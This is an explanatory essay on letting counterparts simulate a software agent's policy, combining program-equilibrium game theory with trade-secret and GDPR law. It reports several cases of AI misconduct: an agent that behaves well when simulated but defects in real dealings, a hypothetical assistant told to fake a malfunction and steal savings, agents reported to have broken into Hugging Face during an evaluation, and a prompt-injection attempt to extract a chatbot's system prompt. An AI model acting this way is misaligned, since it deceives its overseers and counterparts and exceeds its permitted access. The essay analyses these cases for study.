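# Privacy and trade secrets as obstacles to letting a counterpart simulate an agent's policy

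## Why an agent would let a counterpart simulate its policy

In game theory and artificial intelligence, an agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. A software agent's policy is code, or model weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) together with the owner's instructions. The counterpart is the other party to an interaction, which wants to predict the agent's behavior and may also want to exploit it. Simulation means running another agent's policy on a hypothetical situation to see what that agent would do.

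Anyone with a working copy of a software agent can run it repeatedly to estimate how often it would break an agreement. People cannot do this to one another, so a lender can study a borrower's accounts but cannot simulate the borrower. Game theorists have shown that simulation could let agents trust each other where strangers otherwise would not. But an agent's owner has reasons to refuse, since the policy may contain proprietary code, personal data about customers, the lowest price the agent would accept, or a flaw that an opponent could exploit. Some of this counts as a trade secret, which is information that is not generally known, that has value because it is secret, and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) mention the difficulty in one sentence near the end of *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, noting that the simulated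 party has to be willing to share its policy and that this may conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

### Two agents that cannot check each other

Suppose two delivery firms each use a software agent to plan routes. Each agent can send its firm's van to spend one hour delivering a parcel that would take the other firm three hours. The agents deal with each other only once and choose at the same time. If both help, each firm saves two hours. If neither helps, nothing changes. If only one helps, its firm loses one hour and the other firm saves three.

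| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

(The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.)

This is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Defecting leaves an agent one hour better off whatever the other does. The agent gets 3 hours instead of 2 if the other helps, and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. So both defect and both get 0. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone.

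Promises do not help, because each agent would gain by breaking them. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, point out that the players already know everything about the game, so better understanding or communication would change nothing. Even an agent certain that the other will cooperate would defect and collect 3. They note that a binding commitment to cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates does solve the dilemma. An agent has a reason to show its code because code can contain this condition, and a counterpart that inspects the code can see it.

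### Three ways of checking

Game theorists study this situation as a program game. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that can take the other player's program as input before picking an action. In a program equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching programs while the other player's program stays the same. The setting dates from the 1980s, and the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004.

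Tennenholtz's own solution is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2, and a player who submits anything else against it meets defection and gets at most 0. This works in theory but breaks very easily. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on program games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that one extra space in one of the two programs turns cooperation into defection. The owners would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Two firms that have done so can't keep anything in that text secret from each other, so code comparison is a poor fit for owners with something to hide.

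A more flexible program, DupocBot (short for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches all formal proofs up to some length k for one which shows that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. No opponent can exploit it, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets a copy of itself, because each program can cooperate only after proving that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that the search would find no proof and the programs would defect.

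For large k, both programs cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, for proofs of limited length. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a short proof of a statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. If there were a short proof that both programs cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, so the proof exists and the programs find it.

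The same theorem shows that opening a policy can destroy cooperation as well as create it. Critch and colleagues also studied the mirror image of DupocBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds friendlier, because the proof of defection is self-fulfilling. The researchers advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to consider first switching to a rule like DupocBot's.

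Proof also requires a policy that someone can reason about. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, so it defects against an opponent whose code is too tangled to verify, even if that opponent would have cooperated. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

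A program that simulates how its opponent would play against it, and copies that move, never halts when it meets a copy of itself, because each simulation starts another. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability e, and otherwise simulates the opponent's play against this same program and copies the result. When two copies meet, each level of simulation has a chance e of being the last, so with e = 0.05 the chain is 19 simulations long on average. The innermost program cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both real players cooperate.

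It remains to show that a counterpart cannot do better by submitting something else. Say it cooperates with probability p against Oesterheld's program, in simulation and in reality alike. Then the program cooperates with probability e + (1 − e)p. The counterpart gains 3 whenever the program cooperates and pays 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so it expects

3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + p(2 − 3e).

If e is below 2/3, the factor 2 − 3e is positive, so the payoff rises with p. Full cooperation is the best reply and earns 2. Against a counterpart that always defects, the program loses 0.05 on average at e = 0.05, while the counterpart earns only 3e, or 0.15. A smaller e makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chains of simulation.

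Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof because it requires only running the opponent's code, not understanding it. But the calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way when simulated as it does in the real interaction. An agent that could tell the two apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real interaction. Kovařík and colleagues expect this problem to get harder as agents become more capable.

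Mutual inspection also doesn't determine which bargain the players reach. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can support any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as under the worst punishment the others can impose. In one of the outcomes Oesterheld described to Filan, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player gets 0.8 and the second gets 2.4. Both do better than under mutual defection, which is still an equilibrium.

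### When only one side can simulate

In program games, both players can read each other's programs, usually for free. Kovařík and colleagues study a case closer to commerce, in which one side can simulate the other for a fee. In their main example, Alice considers hiring an AI assistant from the company Bobble to manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant does its job, Alice and Bobble split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and siphon off the whole $150,000. Without some check, Alice expects the theft and doesn't hire the assistant, so neither side gains anything.

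Bobble now shares part of the assistant's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run it in a sandbox and learn what it will do. In a new equilibrium, Bobble cheats 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly. Alice is indifferent between simulating and trusting because blind trust carries a 7% chance of losing $100,000, an expected loss of $7,000, which equals the programmer's fee. Bobble is indifferent between cheating and honesty because cheating earns $150,000 in the one case out of six when Alice doesn't simulate, an average of $25,000, which is also what honesty earns. Compared with walking away, Alice ends up $16,250 better off and Bobble $25,000.

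If the fee falls, Alice still simulates five times in six, but Bobble cheats less often. At a fee of $1,000, it would cheat 1% of the time. With the same payoffs, Alice's gain falls to zero when the fee reaches $20,000. The bad equilibrium, in which Bobble would mostly cheat and Alice leaves without simulating, still exists alongside the good one.

The result extends beyond the example. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, when lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation that takes few enough resources creates an equilibrium that is better for both players than any available without it. The proof excludes certain games with ties. Bobble would therefore have a selfish reason to open its code, whether or not Alice demanded it.

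In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simulation can never help the simulated player. Oesterheld told Filan that this is why firms do not show competitors how their trading bots work. Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even when it is free and voluntary. In one small game without simulation, the players settle on payoffs of 2 for the simulator and 1 for the other player. With free simulation, the other player can choose a move that suits it and rely on the simulator to see the move and adapt, which changes the payoffs to 1 and 2.

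In the case most relevant to secrecy, simulation harms both parties. Two people consider founding a company that would be worth 100 to each. Afterwards, one of them will put her share into an account protected by a four-letter password. If her partner can't simulate her, he would have to guess among 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means prison, so he doesn't try and they found the company. If he can easily simulate her, he will learn the password and take her money. She foresees this and doesn't found the company.

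The model makes this example more extreme by assuming that simulation reveals even the outcomes of the other player's random choices. A partner who learned only that she picks her password at random would still not know the password. But many secrets in a real policy, such as a stored price floor or a customer file, are the same in every run, so a simulator that extracts one in a single run knows it from then on.

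### The argument for keeping the policy closed

An owner who thinks through these cases can reason as follows:

1. The counterpart cooperates only if it can check how the agent will act.
2. Checking requires the policy itself.
3. Whoever has the policy learns its secrets.
4. Nobody can take back what the counterpart has learned.

So the owner must choose between cooperation and secrecy.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, but the owner still has to choose between disclosure and secrecy. The delivery firm gains two hours by opening its policy, but if a competitor could use the code to take away a customer worth more than that, the firm should keep the policy closed and accept 0. Premise 4 makes disclosure harder to justify, because the owner can't take a secret back, and its loss keeps harming the owner after the deal that justified the disclosure is over.

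Much of the technical work on the problem aims to make premise 2 or premise 3 false. Partial transparency gives the counterpart some information about the policy but not its full code, and Alice's programmer already worked from only part of Bobble's code. Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a statement about the policy is true without revealing anything else. Run-only copies, encrypted computation and sealed hardware are meant to let the counterpart run a policy without learning what is in it. An AI inspector that the parties erase after it has reported would undermine premise 4. All of these methods also need some assurance that the policy shown is the one that later acts, since an owner could hand over fake code or change the policy afterwards.

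### Whether the counterpart has to check

Premise 1 is false as a general claim, because most trade happens without either party simulating the other. Dafoe and colleagues list the usual substitutes, including repeated dealings, reputation, contracts and a central authority that both sides trust. These work by changing what a defector can expect, so one can calculate how strong they need to be.

Two strangers who can simulate each other have the same incentives to cooperate as they would in a continuing relationship. If the delivery firms meet again with probability d after each exchange, and a firm that defects gets no more help, then cooperation is worth 2/(1 − d) in total and defection is worth 3 once. Cooperation pays when d is at least 1/3. The condition on Oesterheld's program is equivalent, because its chain of simulations continues with probability 1 − e, which exceeds 1/3 exactly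 when e is below 2/3. Oesterheld likens the program to tit for tat, the strategy of starting with cooperation and then copying the other player's last move.

Regular trading partners can easily meet a requirement of a one-in-three chance of dealing again, but Alice and Bobble need a much higher chance. Bobble earns $25,000 per dealing by being honest and $150,000 once by stealing, so the chance of another dealing on the same terms has to be at least five in six. The required chance rises with the gain from theft, and if both sides know which dealing is the last, nothing restrains them in that one.

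A thief also risks its reputation, because strangers who hear about the theft will stay away too. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that an agent puts up as collateral. That collateral is worthless if the agent can abandon it and return under a new name. The owner of a software agent can also replace its policy overnight, so that the agent's record describes a program that no longer runs. A well-known company would still have its own reputation to lose, unlike a company that nobody has heard of.

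Defection gains a delivery firm one hour whatever the other does, so an enforceable contract deters it if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the firm pays, exceeds one hour. For Bobble, that product must exceed $125,000. But Bobble's assistant steals by pretending to malfunction, so Alice would have to convince a court that the loss was no accident. If she succeeds half the time, the penalty has to exceed $250,000, and Bobble has to have the money. States may have no court to enforce a contract, and Dafoe and colleagues write that peace among great powers may depend on commitment problems of this kind.

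There is also some evidence of AI agents cooperating without any of this. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. Some of them ended their own runs to get information for others, which looks irrational for each agent individually. This is weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems, because the agents were apparently pursuing a shared goal, and agents that want the same thing do not face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Copies of one model may also predict each other well simply because they are alike. Agents built by different firms, with different instructions and opposed interests, have neither advantage.

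Premise 1 therefore holds for a narrower class of dealings, which may well include Alice's. Suppose Bobble is a new company with no reputation to lose, registered in a country where she cannot sue. She has only one deposit to make, so Bobble would lose no future business by stealing it, and the theft would look like a software fault. Her only alternative to simulating the assistant is then to keep her money in the bank.

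## What trade secret and data protection law say about showing a policy to another party

Suppose a retailer uses a software agent to buy coffee. A supplier offers a 10% discount on every sack if the retailer commits to 1,000 sacks over the year. The agent could take the discount on the first deliveries and cancel as soon as someone else offers a lower price. Before signing, the supplier therefore asks for a copy of the agent so it can test how the agent responds to invented offers. The retailer has to find out whether it would still have a trade secret once the supplier has the copy, and whether the copy contains information about people that the retailer may not be allowed to share.

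### What counts as a trade secret

Much the same test applies in most of the world because it comes from TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Article 39 requires secrecy, commercial value that comes from the secrecy, and reasonable steps to protect it. Information counts as secret if the people who normally deal with that kind of information don't generally know it and can't readily find it out. The EU adopted these conditions almost word for word in *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016).

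The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 has a similar test. Federal judges in the western states can explain it to juries using the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*. Information fails the test if someone who could profit from it could "readily ascertain" it by proper means, a condition that matters a great deal for an agent that answers questions.

The retailer's agent has four parts, and some are easier to protect than others. Source code is the simplest case, because the US definition of a trade secret expressly covers "programs, or codes" (GovInfo). The original weights are not secret, because they came from a free model that anyone can download. But the retailer then trained the model on its own past negotiations, and only the retailer has the resulting weights. The pricing rules determine, for example, how far above last year's price the agent may go when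 stock runs low. Lawyers at Weil, Gotshal & Manges list pricing models, customer lists and blueprints as conventional trade secrets in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). But a pricing rule would not qualify if any supplier could work it out from a few orders.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model and that users normally don't see, is the part least certain to qualify as a trade secret. The law firm Troutman (2025) points out that users can already observe much of what a system prompt does, such as how it formats answers. Some AI companies also publish their system prompts. An instruction on how to play three coffee suppliers against each other might be valuable as a secret, but an instruction to be polite is not. The definition in TRIPS and the Directive also covers the precise way components fit together, so an agent built largely from public parts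 can be secret as a whole.

### What each way of sharing does to the secret

If the retailer publishes the agent, every supplier can check it, but it is no longer secret. Publishing only part of the agent may make sense. The retailer could publish the rule that the agent never cancels an order after taking a discount, which it wants suppliers to know anyway, and keep the pricing rules secret. Suppliers would then need some assurance that the agent really contains the published rule.

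Showing the policy to a single outsider can also end trade secret protection if that outsider hasn't promised to keep it confidential. In January 2026 a federal court in California dismissed a user's claim that OpenAI had taken "frameworks" she developed in its public AI tool. According to Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, the judge found that she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential, which was inconsistent with taking reasonable measures to keep them secret. OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the outputs, but that did not save her claim. She had no lawyer and the ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a retailer that e-mails its agent to a supplier without a confidentiality agreement.

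Such an agreement gives the supplier a duty of secrecy and the retailer evidence of reasonable measures. The U.S. Code (2021) lists breach of a duty to maintain secrecy among the "improper means" of acquiring a secret, along with theft, bribery and misrepresentation. A third party that gets the secret from the supplier can also be liable if it knew or had reason to know that the supplier owed this duty.

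The confidentiality agreement has to last as long as the secret does. Chambers contrasts two decisions of the federal appeals court in Boston. In *Allstate v. Fougere* (2023), confidentiality obligations and access restrictions supported the owner's claim. In *Analog Technologies v. Analog Devices* (2024), the claim failed because the agreement then in force no longer obliged the other company to limit its use of the information. If the duty of confidence ends with the coffee contract, the supplier may be free to use what it learned afterwards.

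A supplier that signs a confidentiality agreement still remembers what it has read, and the retailer has to notice and prove any misuse. If the supplier has read the pricing rules, it can quote a slightly higher price and blame the harvest. That would be as hard to prove as Bobble's faked malfunction, so damages would have to be far larger than the supplier's gain to deter it. The agreement works better against misuse that leaves traces, such as the retailer's code turning up in a competitor's product.

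Under run-only access, the supplier submits offers and sees the answers but can't read the agent's code or weights. The nearest legal precedent is ordinary software. A company can sell a program to millions of people and keep its source code as a trade secret, because buyers can't easily recover the source code from the version they receive. The retailer's code and weights get the same protection as long as the agent's answers don't reveal them. But a language model is built to give helpful answers, and a user may be able to get it to output its own instructions.

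### When a counterpart may work the secret out

A trade secret gives weaker protection than a patent, because its owner has no claim against someone who finds the same information honestly. Under the US statute, reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means of acquiring a trade secret, so a competitor may buy a machine, take it apart and use what it learns.

EU law is similar but gives more weight to contracts. Article 3 of the Directive allows people to obtain a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public. They may do the same with a product that they lawfully possess if they are "free from any legally valid duty to limit the acquisition of the trade secret". Read literally, the article makes a contractual ban on such study effective for a copy that the retailer gives to one supplier, but the ban may not work for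 an agent on the retailer's public website.

An agent that runs on the retailer's own servers and answers only this supplier doesn't fit either description well, since the supplier never possesses it. The supplier would probably have to rely on the Directive's general allowance for honest commercial practices. A footnote to the TRIPS article treats breach of contract as contrary to such practices, so a contractual ban on reverse engineering should help the retailer here too.

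In the United States, the ban may let the retailer sue for breach of contract but not for theft of a trade secret. Troutman cites *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel*, in which a California federal court held in 2012 that violating terms of service does not make reverse engineering an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Chambers considers it possible that courts will treat manipulative prompts as improper, especially where the terms of use forbid them, because the statute lists breach of a duty as an improper means. However, the statute refers to a duty "to maintain secrecy", and a promise not to probe an agent is not obviously such a duty. A careful owner would therefore get written promises both to maintain secrecy and not to probe the agent.

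This matters most when the information is passed to a third party. If the supplier reconstructs the pricing rules and sells them to a rival retailer, the owner has no contract with that rival. The owner can bring a trade secret claim against the rival only if the supplier's conduct was improper.

### A lawsuit over questions to a chatbot

American courts had a chance to settle this when OpenEvidence, a medical AI company in Massachusetts, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers clinical questions. Doctors can use it without limit after entering their US healthcare provider identification number, while members of the public get two questions a week. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie registered with the number of a medical professional in Florida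 and that, in November 2024, he entered dozens of prompts that mixed medical questions with requests for the system prompt. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection.

OpenEvidence sued under trade secret, computer fraud, copyright circumvention, contract and unfair competition law. To show that it had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, it said that it encrypted its code, trained the model to resist such prompts, prohibited them in its terms of use, and let only a handful of employees see the system prompt. It accepted that companies may test a rival's product to compare performance, just as a soda maker may buy a competitor's soda and taste it. But it argued that prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the competitor's premises to get the recipe.

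Pathway Medical replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the case rested on a single 15-minute chat from which it had obtained nothing. The chatbot had mostly answered that the question was outside its scope. Mullie, a Canadian doctor, has no American provider number, and Pathway said that OpenEvidence's staff had used invalid numbers to get into Pathway's product. Pathway also argued that the civil statute does not cover failed attempts, and that OpenEvidence had never identified its trade secret. Massachusetts courts expect an owner to describe the secret clearly enough to separate it from what is public. OpenEvidence had called its system prompt a "crown jewel" and a "blueprint" but had not shown the text to the court, even under seal.

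An owner that sues to protect a policy therefore has to let at least a judge see some of it. The defendant may have to disclose its own files too. OpenEvidence, for example, asked for Pathway's source code.

The Pathway case ended before the court ruled on these arguments, so it left open whether getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt is theft or lawful reverse engineering. Doximity, another competitor that OpenEvidence was suing, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the complaint in October 2025. *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations in the Doximity suit. *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (Manganis, 2026) reported an agreement in principle between all three companies on October 15, 2026, and *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal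 battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported five days later that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled.

The retailer can't rely on a court to settle what the law leaves open, so its contract with the supplier should do so. The contract could list the scenarios the supplier may test, forbid attempts to recover the agent's instructions, code or weights, and make the agent's answers confidential. Chambers also suggests logging what users ask, issuing credentials that give only limited access, and testing a model's resistance to extraction before releasing it. The logs would provide evidence if the supplier tested scenarios outside the agreed list.

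OpenEvidence's comparison with soda fails when ordinary answers reveal the secret. To learn whether the agent will keep its word, the supplier has to see how the agent reacts to rival offers at many prices. Those answers also reveal the pricing rules, so the supplier can learn them without any trick. A ban on prompt injection would protect the retailer's system prompt but not these rules, so the retailer also has to limit what the supplier may ask and how it may use the answers.

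### When the policy contains personal data

The retailer may decide that a discount is worth giving up its own trade secrets, but it can't waive other people's rights over their data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A purchasing agent may hold such data in plain text, such as in notes on individual sales representatives. Its weights may also contain personal data, since the retailer trained them on years of e-mails with those representatives, but that question is harder to settle.

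In its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and told authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if two risks are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

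Sharing a model can therefore change its legal status. The Board distinguishes between a model that only a company's employees can use and one that is open to an unknown number of people with unknown methods of attack. The retailer's agent might count as anonymous while only the purchasing department uses it, but not once a supplier has the weights and unlimited time to study them. Run-only access lowers the risk that the supplier extracts personal data from the weights, but the agent can still disclose such data in its answers, for example by mentioning a representative's illness when asked about delivery dates.

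If the model does contain personal data, handing over a copy counts as processing and needs a legal basis, which a confidentiality agreement doesn't provide. The retailer would probably rely on its legitimate interests. Under the Board's three-step test, it has to name a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. Winning a discount is a lawful interest. Necessity is harder to show, because the supplier could query the agent to learn whether it cancels orders, or test a version trained on invented e-mails. A supplier that runs the copy for its own purposes also takes on legal duties, and the Board expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained it lawfully.

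Removing the names may help. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU Court of Justice held that whether data stripped of names are personal data for a given recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people. But a supplier reading records of old negotiations its own sales team took part in would easily recognize its staff.

### Letting a neutral examiner look

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a conflict between trade secrecy and the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment had rated the customer too great a risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but Dun & Bradstreet cited its trade secrets and declined to give more detail.

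The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over the algorithm would not have been enough, because most people can't understand a complex formula. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. That amounts to the company running its own policy on a hypothetical case and reporting the answer. So, at least for this purpose, the customer doesn't need the policy itself, contrary to the second premise of the argument for secrecy.

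If a company claims that even the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

The retailer and the supplier could copy this arrangement by contract. They could appoint a software auditor bound by confidentiality to run the agent on the supplier's scenarios and report only whether it ever takes the discount and then cancels. The supplier would get its answer, and only the auditor would see the pricing rules.

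The judgment doesn't entitle the supplier to any of this. Only human beings have the right to an explanation, so a coffee company can't invoke it, although a self-employed grower might if the agent's automatic rejection affected the grower seriously enough. No authority has to examine a policy just because two companies want to do business. Official review is also slow. The Austrian court sent its questions to Luxembourg in 2022 and waited about three years for the answers, which is longer than a one-year coffee contract would last.

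A private auditor would be faster, but the retailer would have to trust the auditor with everything it wanted to keep from the supplier, and an auditor that works for many retailers would accumulate all their secrets. The supplier would have to trust the auditor's competence, since a few hundred test runs can miss the one situation in which the agent cancels. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain a decision it had already made, but the supplier wants to know what the agent will decide over the coming year, and the retailer could replace the agent the day after the auditor leaves.

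## Private information in a policy, and disclosing it on conditions

Some secrets in a policy are valuable intellectual property. A rival of the coffee retailer could use the retailer's code or trained weights in its own business. *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues, 2023) describes the same danger in negotiations, where firms share proprietary information that the other side may use to compete with them if the deal fails.

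Other secrets are valuable because the counterpart would act on them. If a coffee supplier knew the highest price the retailer would pay, it would charge exactly that much, though a software company would have no use for the same fact. Economists call this highest price the retailer's reservation price. It is private information, meaning that only one side knows it, as are a seller's costs and the point at which an agent gives in to a threat.

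A confidentiality agreement does little to protect facts such as a buyer's price limit, because the supplier can use them without leaving evidence. But a price limit soon goes out of date, so disclosing it matters less if next year's limit is different.

Language models often leak such facts. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models as agents that deal with an outsider for their owner. In one scenario, the agent is selling a car for $15,000 and must not reveal that the owner would take $12,000. In a final set of test conversations, the models that generally followed their owner's wishes still leaked a withheld fact 18% of the time. The most cautious models leaked 1% of the time but declined legitimate requests in 82% of the conversations.

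An agent that never mentions its limit can still reveal it through its offers. In an example from *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026), an agent negotiates a health insurance premium with a budget of $3,000, which a cryptographic proof hides from the insurer. The agent offers $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first. If the insurer assumes the increases will keep shrinking at that rate, it can estimate the budget at about $3,017. The paper's remedy is to randomize the offers so that similar budgets produce similar sequences. This made attackers' guesses 43–50% less accurate, and 90.4% of the negotiations still succeeded.

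### Whether an agent has to hide when it gives in to threats

*Zero-Knowledge Cooperation*, a post by the user bryjnar on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent must hide the point at which it gives in to threats. Refusing a threat may harm the agent, but a reputation for refusing means it receives fewer threats. Few agents should refuse every threat, however high the stakes. If someone plausibly threatens to destroy the planet unless you pay £100, you should pay. The agent would therefore like everyone to believe that it never gives in, while still giving in when the stakes are high enough. An adversary that learned the threshold could make a threat just above it and would need only one attempt. The post concludes that an agent should not hand over its source code. It also advises agents to conceal past surrenders and to avoid counterparts that seem to be testing them with escalating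 threats.

This argument doesn't apply to an agent that really never gives in. Such an agent gains by showing its code, because an adversary that reads it will see that threatening it would waste money.

An agent that sometimes gives in to threats can also publish its policy, including the odds that it pays, as long as it gives in rarely enough. Suppose an adversary spends $10 to make a threat and demands $100. If the agent pays at random in 9% of cases, the adversary collects an average of $9 per threat, for an average loss of $1. Even a fixed threshold is safe to publish if any threat big enough to exceed it would cost more to make than the agent would pay. The post assumes that bigger threats usually cost more.

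An agent needs secrecy only if an adversary could exceed its threshold at a profit. Some owners will still want such a threshold, because an adversary may not read the code or may miscalculate, and refusing the adversary could then be disastrous. The 9% rule also depends on the adversary's costs, which are private information.

But hiding the threshold can hurt both sides, because an adversary that guesses too low may make a threat, meet a refusal and carry the threat out. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, propose a way to limit this damage. Suppose a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a shop unless the shop leaves the local market. The shop can instruct its agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead,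 with the same chance of success, and if the agent refuses and the rival burns it, the shop is unharmed.

The rival loses nothing by this change, whereas a commitment never to give in would leave it no chance of success. But the rival has to trust that the agent takes both threats equally seriously. In principle, the shop can prove this without revealing when the agent gives in. In tests on 101 scenarios, simply instructing a language model to take both threats equally seriously did far worse than a procedure that first translated the threat to burn money into the equivalent ordinary threat and then had the model respond to that in a fresh context.

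### What it costs to hide a price

Hiding the lowest price a seller will accept can prevent a sale that would benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer values a machine at 100, and the seller's cost of supplying it is 20 or 80 with equal chance, but only the seller knows which. The buyer makes a single offer, and the seller accepts any offer that covers its cost. An offer of 80 always succeeds and earns the buyer 20. An offer of 20 succeeds half the time and then earns 80, for an average of 40. The buyer therefore offers 20, and a seller whose cost is 80 refuses, although the buyer values the machine at 20 more than that cost. Expected total gains are 40 (half of 80) instead of the 50 (half of 80 plus half of 20) they would be if the two always traded.

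Secrecy doesn't help the seller here, because the seller earns nothing whether its cost is low or high. Secrecy would help a low-cost seller if the buyer thought the chance of a high cost was above 75%. The buyer would then do better to offer 80, and the seller would make 60.

The buyer can't solve the problem by asking the seller for its cost and paying accordingly, because a low-cost seller would claim that its cost is 80. If the buyer can't verify the claim and wants every sale to go through, it must pay at least 80 whatever the seller says. The buyer would then gain at most 20, half of what it expects to gain by offering a price of 20.

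### When silence gives the answer away

The high-cost seller might instead prove its cost, for example by showing audited accounts. Work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, published separately in 1981, suggests that this would be enough. Suppose equal numbers of sellers have goods worth 100, 80 and 60, each seller can prove the value of its good, and buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth. If nobody proves anything, buyers pay 80. The owners of the best goods therefore prove their value and get 100. The remaining goods are worth 70 on average, so the owners of goods worth 80 prove their value too. Buyers then know that a seller who proves nothing has a good worth 60. Economists call this process unravelling.

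Unravelling could also defeat an agent that hides how it responds to threats. If agents could prove their thresholds, those with high ones would have a reason to, and adversaries would then suspect every silent agent of having a low one. The secrecy that *Zero-Knowledge Cooperation* recommends works best while agents can't prove their thresholds.

But unravelling fails in the machine sale. If the high-cost seller proves that its cost is 80, the buyer offers exactly 80 and the seller still makes no profit, so it has no reason to disclose its cost. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which a buyer can prove how much it values a good before the seller names a price. A buyer that reveals its exact value pays that full value.

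A vaguer proof can work better. Suppose the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, so the buyer's best offer is 50. If a seller with a cost of 60 proves only that its cost is above 50, the buyer's best offer rises to 75 and the seller makes 15. Ali and colleagues show that voluntary disclosure can lead to a wide range of outcomes, some of which leave the informed side worse off than if it couldn't disclose anything. With only two possible costs, however, the high-cost seller has no useful vague proof, because it can only prove that its cost is 80 or say nothing.

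Unravelling also needs a counterpart that responds to small differences. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, consider a buyer who chooses among a few fixed options. In a simple case, quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the buyer takes the product with an add-on if she expects a quality of at least 0.75. A seller who profits only if she does needs to prove only that quality is above 0.5, because the average is then 0.75. A seller with a quality of 0.9 gains nothing by proving more, so the buyer can't tell that product from one with a quality of 0.55.

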